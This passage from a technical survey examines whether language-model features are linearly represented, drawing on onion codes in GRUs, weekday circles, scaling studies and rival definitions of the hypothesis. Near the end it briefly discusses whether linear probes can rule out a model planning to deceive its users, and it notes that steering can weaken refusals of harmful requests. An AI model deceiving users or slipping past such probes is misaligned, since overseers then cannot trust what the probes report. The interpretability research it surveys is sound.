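Ideally, researchers would test whether representations become more linear with size by measuring the same feature in models of several sizes, using both a linear and a nonlinear probe. The linear probe's score alone can be misleading, since it may be higher in a larger model only because that model contains more information about the feature.

In an invented example, a linear probe for the locations of cities scores 0.60 on a small model and 0.90 on a large one, while a nonlinear probe scores 0.62 and 0.92. The large model contains much more geographical information, but the linear probe misses the same small amount in both. If the nonlinear probe had instead scored 0.90 on the small model, the small model would have contained the information in a less linear form. That conclusion would still need a control to show that the nonlinear probe hadn't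 learned the locations itself.

The studies that Lee and colleagues list show that linear features occur across a wide range of sizes:

- Movie-review sentiment has a linear representation in the smallest GPT-2 and in Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters.
- Truthfulness and honesty have one in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.
- So do the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books, in Llama 2 and Pythia.

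A list like this shows that smaller models have linear features too, but it can't show whether these features become more common as models grow.

Training data may matter as much as width. Lee and colleagues describe work by Merullo and colleagues on GPT-J and OLMo 7B, two models of similar size. Merullo and colleagues found linear representations of relations between words that often occur together in the training text, such as countries and their capitals, but not of relations between words that seldom do, such as companies and their chief executives. The models may have encoded the rarer relations nonlinearly, or they may not have learned them well. A larger model that also trains on more text may represent more relations linearly because the facts appear more often in that text, regardless of the model's width. Comparisons across sizes therefore need to keep the training text the same.

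Results also depend on the choice of test. Lee and colleagues note that adding and subtracting word vectors from GloVe, an early set, solved 75 per cent of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30 per cent in a larger, more varied one.

An earlier version of Xu's *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (2026) made the most explicit claim about size. It tested whether the distances between hidden states align with the differences that the unembedding uses. It covered seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and three models from other families. In models up to 1,024 wide, the late layers gradually lost this alignment during training, even while predictions kept improving, but in models at least 2,048 wide they kept it.

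Xu traced the loss to a few dominant directions that had moved away from the directions the unembedding uses. Removing the dominant directions restored the alignment, so the useful information was still there. The result therefore isn't a change from a nonlinear to a linear code, although it looks like one.

Alignment can be poor even when the relevant information is linearly readable. Suppose a state has two entries. The first varies between −50 and 50 and the unembedding gives it zero weight, while the second is 1 or −1 and determines the next token. Distances between states depend almost entirely on the first entry, so the alignment is poor, yet a linear map can read the second entry perfectly. In all these models, predictions must be linearly readable by the last layer, because the unembedding is a linear map.

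The claim about size is also provisional. The abstract of the later version drops it and reports an effect in models of every size tested.

Other studies compare the overall shape of the hidden states, and their results give little support to a simple effect of size:

- In *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), the number of parameters was a weak predictor of how closely the distances between tokens resembled those on a branching tree. The model family, the type of text and the layer mattered more in combination.
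- Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, found the same sequence of three phases during training in OLMo models from 1 to 7 billion parameters and Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion.
- According to *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026), training choices such as the number of examples per update affect a common measure of how many directions the unembedding uses. Two models of different sizes may therefore differ in shape because of how their developers trained them.

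None of these measures tests whether a particular feature is linear. An effect that shows up only in large models may also exist in small ones but be hard to detect. In *Training-Driven Representational Geometry Modularization Predicts Brain Alignment in Language Models* (2026), only larger models such as Pythia-1B showed a consistent relationship between curvature and how well hidden states predict brain activity. The paper attributes this partly to training noise hiding the relationship in smaller models.

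These comparisons would also miss a change that happens below a width of 512, the width of the smallest Pythia model (70 million parameters). This limits how well they can explain the copying experiment, where the onion code was clearest at widths of 48 and 64, and GRUs with a width of 512 already had a nearly complete set of separate subspaces.

### Whether large models have width to spare

The copying result can be extended to large models by assuming either that they have plenty of width and so don't need a magnitude code, or that they have so many features to store that they are at least as crowded as the smallest GRUs.

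The curved features fit the first view quite well. Circles for weekdays and months, a number helix and a character count would together take up about 20 dimensions, or 0.5% of a model width of 4,096. A model can easily represent a few important features in separate subspaces.

But these are only a few of the features a model has to store. Gurnee and colleagues analysed Claude 3.5 Haiku with a dictionary of 10 million features. If a model of width 4,096 had that many, it would have about 2,400 per dimension, while the copying GRU of width 64 had about four combinations of token and position per dimension. The comparison is very rough, because researchers choose the size of the dictionary and one feature of the model may appear as several dictionary vectors. Capacity also depends heavily on how many features are active at once. Still, the total number of features is not evidence that large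 models have spare capacity.

The character count shows one way a large model can represent a feature in a limited number of dimensions. Using 150 perpendicular directions would keep every count completely separate, but would take far too many dimensions for one feature. Squeezing the counts into six dimensions causes interference. Neighbouring counts have similar vectors, but as the gap between counts grows, their vectors become partly opposite and then somewhat similar again. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced this pattern by simulating 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its nearest neighbours and repelled the rest.

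A large model can therefore be short of dimensions and still distinguish values by direction. The vectors for different counts are similar in length, so the model compresses the feature without using magnitude. This is evidence against the idea that a shortage of dimensions leads directly to an onion code.

The curve and the onion code solve different problems, so this evidence doesn't settle the question. The curve fits many possible values of one quantity into a few dimensions, but only one value is present at a time. The copying networks had to store as many as nine independent tokens at once. A better comparison would be a language model that has to keep a long list in a single hidden state.

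Transformers seldom have to store a whole sequence in one hidden state, but recurrent language models without attention do, and even wide ones can run short of dimensions. At width 512, the copying GRUs had about 57 dimensions for each of nine positions. At the same rate, a width of 4,096 would hold 72 positions, or only a few sentences of text, with no room for anything else. Such a model might discard most tokens or store summaries instead. But if it had to repeat a long passage exactly, it would have the same kind of shortage as the narrow GRUs, despite being 64 times as wide as the larger of them.

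## The dispute over what the linear representation hypothesis claims

The onion code and the weekday circle are the two best-known counterexamples to the linear representation hypothesis. Researchers have argued more about what these counterexamples refute than about the experiments themselves, because they do not all define the hypothesis the same way.

### What the strong hypothesis rules out

Smith separated the strong hypothesis from the weak one because the usual wording, that networks represent features as directions, leaves open how many features it covers. But the strong hypothesis now has several versions. Lee and colleagues state it as the claim that every feature a network uses has a linear direction. Csordás and colleagues take it to mean that linear encodings are enough for a full mechanistic analysis of a network. Braun's version covers all features "or the vast majority".

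A single nonlinear feature refutes the first version of the hypothesis. It refutes the second only if the analysis depends on that feature, and it does not refute the third. In the narrowest GRUs, the onion code holds nearly all the information the network has to store, so for those networks it is evidence against all three versions.

The versions also cover different networks. Engels and colleagues describe the hypothesis as a claim about pretrained large language models, so the onion code, which appears in a GRU trained on random symbols, can't refute it. Csordás and colleagues apply the hypothesis to neural networks in general, so the onion code is a counterexample to their version. The weekday circle is a counterexample to the first version but not the second, because it breaks only the requirement that each feature be one-dimensional, which Csordás and colleagues set aside.

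The toy onion code breaks the strong hypothesis only if different features need different directions. In that code, "b in position 2" lies along a direction, but "b in position 1" lies along the same one. Requiring different directions seems fair, since otherwise the direction wouldn't identify the feature.

### Olah's two conditions

In July 2024, Chris Olah of Anthropic proposed a definition that doesn't depend on single directions. A representation is linear if it meets two conditions:

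- Composition as addition: when several features are present, their vectors add.
- Intensity as scaling: making a feature stronger multiplies its vector by a larger number.

A feature may have any number of dimensions, but the second condition limits its shape. Points on the same ray from zero must have the same meaning and differ only in strength, so points with different meanings must lie in different directions from zero.

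A weekday circle centred on zero passes this test. In the earlier example, Wednesday was at (−0.22, 0.97). Doubling this gives (−0.44, 1.94), which is at the same angle and so represents Wednesday more strongly. This fits the experiments on Mistral 7B, where the angle seemed to determine the day.

A circle that isn't centred on the origin can fail the test. With the centre at (3, 0), Tuesday is at (3.62, 0.78) and Thursday is at (2.10, 0.43). Multiplying Tuesday by 0.58 gives (2.10, 0.45), so a weakly represented Tuesday would look almost the same as a Thursday. Olah allows for this by letting a constant vector shift the zero point. The circle passes again once we subtract (3, 0).

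Engels and colleagues accepted the distinction. They renamed their paper from *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. In the revised version, they split the hypothesis into two claims. They dispute the claim that each feature lies along a line, but not the claim that the hidden state is a sum of a few features.

They also proposed a replacement, where the hidden state is a sum of irreducible features, each in its own small subspace, with the subspaces nearly perpendicular. This is stricter than the one-dimensional version, because we can always describe a plane with two directions, so a defender of the strong hypothesis could call the circle's horizontal and vertical coordinates two separate one-dimensional features.

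The circle is therefore a counterexample only if its coordinates are not features in their own right. Engels and colleagues have good reason to think they aren't, because the two coordinates depend heavily on each other. Olah suggests continuity as another reason. If a model places midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, it is more natural to treat the days as one continuous feature than as several features that happen to occur together.

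### Whether the onion code passes Olah's test

The onion code meets the first condition because the hidden state is a sum of scaled token vectors. Whether it meets the second depends on what we count as a feature, and the toy model with a decay of 0.4 has three candidates.

Suppose first that the feature is the symbol "b". Increasing its scale from 0.16 to 0.4 moves "b" from the third position to the second rather than making it stronger, so the code fails.

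Now let the feature be "b in position 2", whose vector is 0.4b at full strength. At two-fifths strength its vector would be 0.16b, which is also the vector for "b in position 3" at full strength. The two features lie on the same ray, so the code fails again. A defender could reply that a token is either in a position or not, so partial strengths never arise. That reply is consistent, but the code then passes only because the condition has nothing to test.

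The last candidate is the total amount of "b" in the state, which is 1.4 for the sequence "bb" and 0.4 for "ab". This feature adds, scales and can be read linearly. But the network needs the order of the tokens, and getting the order from these totals takes a nonlinear calculation, so this choice only moves the nonlinearity into the definition of the feature.

The first two candidates are closer to what the network has to output, so it seems fairest to say that the onion code has the addition property but not the scaling property. Strictly, this conclusion applies only to the toy model. In trained networks, a token's direction may change with its position, as Momeni and colleagues found in their LSTM. That would put the positions on separate rays and bring the code closer to Olah's definition.

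Olah also considered a third condition, that a linear function can recover a feature's strength with only a little noise. This follows from the other two conditions for well-separated one-dimensional features, but he wasn't confident that it belonged in the definition. The onion code is a good argument for including it, or at least for reporting it separately, because linear recovery can distinguish the narrow GRUs' code from the separate subspaces in the wide ones, which addition alone can't do.

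However, Garg and colleagues point out that the next layer has only as many linear readouts as neurons, while the hidden state may hold exponentially many features. The layer must therefore do more than extract features individually. They treat linear representation and linear access as separate claims, and the onion code satisfies only the claim of linear representation.

Csordás and colleagues place the onion code outside the hypothesis for two reasons: a token has the same direction at every position, and no position is independently accessible, because only the largest token can be read at any moment. The second reason concerns decoding, which Olah's two conditions don't cover.

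They then quote Olah's warning that if representations are not mathematically linear, it is "back to the drawing board" for questions such as how to think about a network's weights. The warning applies only partly here. Because the state is a sum, a weight matrix W acts on each token separately:

W(a + 0.4b) = Wa + 0.4Wb

We can still work out what the weights do to each token's vector, but it is much harder to tell from the result which token was in which position.

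### Hidden states as sums of concepts

Many researchers use a simpler definition, in which a hidden state is a weighted sum of feature vectors. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, show that a plain sum leaves out how the features relate to each other. Adding a "duck" vector to a "capybara" vector gives the same result whether the duck is sitting on the capybara or the capybara is sitting on the duck.

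One remedy they discuss is to multiply each vector by its own matrix before adding:

r = Ax + By

If A and B are random orthogonal matrices, a feature's direction in the first place is nearly perpendicular to its direction in the second, so a linear readout can usually tell the two places apart. The toy onion code has the same form, with A equal to the identity matrix and B equal to 0.4 times the identity. It still encodes order, since "ab" gives (1, 0.4) and "ba" gives (0.4, 1). But both matrices leave a symbol's direction unchanged, so the linear readout no longer works.

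Wattenberg and Viégas worry that a sparse autoencoder would find a duplicate of each feature for every place it can occupy. In the copying task, that would mean 270 dictionary vectors for 30 symbols. With an onion code, the dictionary would instead have too few vectors to reveal the order of the tokens, as in the earlier two-symbol example.

Zhang and McCoy define the hypothesis as the claim that each concept has a vector and the hidden state is the unweighted sum of the vectors for the concepts present. They set no condition on strength, dimension or readability, so whether a hidden state fits the definition depends almost entirely on which concepts are chosen.

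If each combination of token and position is a concept, the onion code meets this definition, with 0.4b as the vector for "b in position 2". The weekday circle also meets it, with one vector for each day. Zhang and McCoy object to treating combinations as basic concepts because this hides what "b in position 1" and "b in position 2" have in common, and because natural language would need far too many of them. If the concepts are the tokens alone, the vectors for the sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 have the same sum. The onion code then doesn't meet the definition, but neither do the separate subspaces in the widest GRUs, which are linear under the other definitions.

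The proposed alternative is the tensor product representation, which combines a vector for the token with a vector for its position. In an exploratory experiment, the tensor product formula still worked on some combinations left out of the data used to fit it. A list of unrelated concept vectors could not have predicted the missing combinations, so this result is evidence that the networks build combinations systematically.

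Zhang and McCoy say that the onion code and the circle both conflict with the linear representation hypothesis because networks don't always encode concepts in one dimension. That reason is right for the circle but misleading for the onion code. In the toy model, every combination of token and position lies along a single line, and the conflict arises because nine positions share that line.

A tensor product can also describe how the onion code encodes information, but a linear readout cannot recover that information exactly because the position vectors are not linearly independent.

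### One model, one layer and one feature

Lee and colleagues argue that the hypothesis can be judged true or false only for a given model, location, feature and dataset, not in general. Their formal definition has separate conditions for forming a representation and for using it.

Let h(x) be the hidden state for input x, y(x) the true value of the feature, and ℓ a measure of error. The network has formed a linear representation of the feature if some matrix W and vector b satisfy

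average of ℓ(W h(x) + b, y(x)) ≤ ε

where the average is over the chosen data and ε is the largest acceptable error. The network uses the representation if a specified change to it alters the output in the way the feature predicts.

This makes the onion result more precise. In the toy model with two symbols and two positions, a linear readout always gets the first token right, but the best one for the second token is wrong a quarter of the time. The network therefore linearly represents only the first token if ε is 0.1, and both tokens if ε is 0.3, although the second readout isn't very useful. For the trained GRUs of width 64, a linear probe for the whole sequence was wrong about 99 per cent of the time, so the claim of linear representation fails at any sensible tolerance.

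The choice of feature matters as much for the weekday circle. If the feature is which of the seven days it is, a linear map can score each day so that the correct one always scores highest. If the feature is instead the day's number, from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday, the best linear map from the circle explains only 66 per cent of the variance, by a short calculation that isn't in the survey. That map gives 5.8 for Friday (day 5) and 5.0 for Sunday (day 7). A claim about "the weekday" is therefore ambiguous until someone says which feature they mean.

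However, the definition covers only decoding and doesn't require features to add or to be one-dimensional. The circle satisfies it, but Lee and colleagues list the circle alongside the onion code as a counterexample, apparently because they had the older wording about directions in mind when they compiled the list.

The condition on use also applies only to features that already meet the condition on formation. The onion edit changed the narrow GRUs' outputs as predicted, which is strong evidence that they use the code, but the definition doesn't cover a representation that a linear map can't read, even if the network uses it.

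An earlier definition by Park and colleagues, also covered in the survey, handles this case better. It has three parts: the differences between paired examples share a subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. In the toy onion code, changing the second token from "a" to "b" always adds (−0.4, 0.4), so the first and third parts hold, but the second fails.

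Park and colleagues proved that the three parts of the hypothesis can be unified, but only for a model's final layer and the word it is about to predict. In the copying task, the model outputs the second token a step later, so the onion code doesn't contradict their proof. It does show that in other settings we can't infer success at probing from success at steering.

### Whether anything could refute the weak hypothesis

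Lee and colleagues doubt that the weak hypothesis should be called a hypothesis, because it is almost impossible to refute. It claims only that some features are represented linearly, so a defender can dismiss any counterexample as not one of those features.

The weak hypothesis, that some features are linear, can't be refuted by exceptions, but a single good example proves it, and there are many. It is therefore better described as settled than as untestable. But it gives little reason to expect a new feature to be linear, which is a problem when researchers cite it to justify using a linear tool on one.

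In the survey, the theoretical arguments for linear features apply to a model's final layer, while experiments usually find the clearest linear features in the middle layers. The theory therefore can't justify a probe there, even if the probe works well.

One response is to turn the hypothesis into a theory that makes risky predictions. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, start from the assumption that

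f(x) = A z(x)

where f(x) is the model's vector for a text, the columns of A are directions, and z(x) lists the strengths of the features. No strength is negative, and at most K are above zero at once. The directions must also be far enough apart that no combination of up to 2K of them comes close to cancelling out. This ensures that some function can recover the strengths, though it need not be a linear one.

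From this they proved that, under certain conditions, larger and larger sparse autoencoders should recover more and more of the same underlying features, starting with the most common. Many researchers expect the opposite, that features are unstable and keep splitting into narrower ones as the autoencoder grows. Peng and colleagues tested their predictions on two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors, using autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features:

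- About 70 per cent of the features in autoencoders of size 4,000 had a match in every larger one.
- Autoencoders trained on different kinds of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their features. A standard method that ranks directions by variation shared at most 15 per cent, and usually none.
- In three hierarchies, including one of places and one of species, the largest autoencoders recovered both the broad and the narrow categories best. Some broad features disappeared at middle sizes and then came back, as the theory predicts.

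The returning features are the most impressive result, because few people would have predicted them without the theory. The other two predictions are looser, since they don't specify how many shared features count as "many". And if a prediction failed, the reason might only be a badly trained autoencoder.

These tests would also miss an onion code. If the features are combinations of token and position, the toy code breaks the assumption, because "b in position 1" and "b in position 2" have the same direction and cancel when we subtract one from the other. If the features are instead the 30 symbols, with strengths such as 1.4 and 0.4, the toy code satisfies the assumption. Even reliably finding those 30 directions would not reveal the order of the tokens.

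A dictionary with one direction for each weekday on the circle also violates this assumption when K is 2 or more, because any three directions in a plane can be scaled so that they sum to zero.

Braun calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformer language models but defends linear methods as approximations. But the strong claim is very demanding, since it requires every feature to have a direction that stays the same in all contexts, measures the feature's strength, and can be used to change that feature without affecting others. The last requirement fails because steering a model towards positive sentiment can also make it refuse fewer harmful requests.

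Braun also cites the onion code as evidence from recurrent networks and small language models, but Csordás and colleagues tested only GRUs. For transformers, the circles and the side effects of steering are good evidence against independent one-dimensional features, but not against addition, which Olah considers the most important part of the hypothesis.

One reason to keep using linear methods is statistical. A steering vector for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers has 4,096 values to learn, while a general linear transformation of the same state has about 16.8 million. As Braun explains, a more flexible method can represent the true structure better but may fit the training examples and fail on new ones. With only a few hundred examples, the simpler method may work better even if its assumption is wrong.

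Lee and colleagues partly accept this, agreeing that results obtained with linear tools remain valid as observations even where the hypothesis fails. This defence is sufficient when researchers can check directly whether a tool works. For example, they can test whether a steering vector changes a model's behaviour without needing a theory of all features.

A conclusion that depends on finding nothing requires more than the weak hypothesis. If a linear probe finds no sign that a model is planning to deceive its users, we can infer that there is no such plan only if the model would have represented it linearly. Estimates of how many features remain to be found rest on a similar assumption. Olah suggested that Claude might have at least a hundred times more features than the 13 million then known, because it has learned about far more streets and small businesses than those features covered.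 That inference assumes that a model has a separate feature for each thing it has learned about, which is close to the strong hypothesis.

The table applies the main definitions to the toy onion code, treating the token at each position as the feature, and to an ideal weekday circle centred on zero.

| Definition | Onion code | Weekday circle |
|---|---|---|
| Smith, strong: every feature has its own direction | Fails, because positions share directions | Fails, because the days need a plane |
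| Smith, weak: some features have their own direction | Can't refute it | Can't refute it |
| Olah: features add | Passes | Passes |
| Olah: strength scales a feature's vector | Fails, unless partial strengths are ruled out | Passes |
| Engels and colleagues: features add and have nearly perpendicular subspaces | Fails, because positions share a subspace | Passes |
| Garg and colleagues: linear representation | Passes | Passes |
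| Garg and colleagues: linear access | Fails after the first token | Passes, with a threshold |
| Zhang and McCoy: sum of concept vectors | Passes, with one concept per token and position | Passes, with one concept per day |
| Lee and colleagues: a linear map reads the feature within a set error | Fails after the first token, if the tolerance is strict | Passes for which day it is, fails for the day's number |
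| Peng and colleagues: sparse sum of directions that don't cancel | Fails | Fails, with one direction per day |
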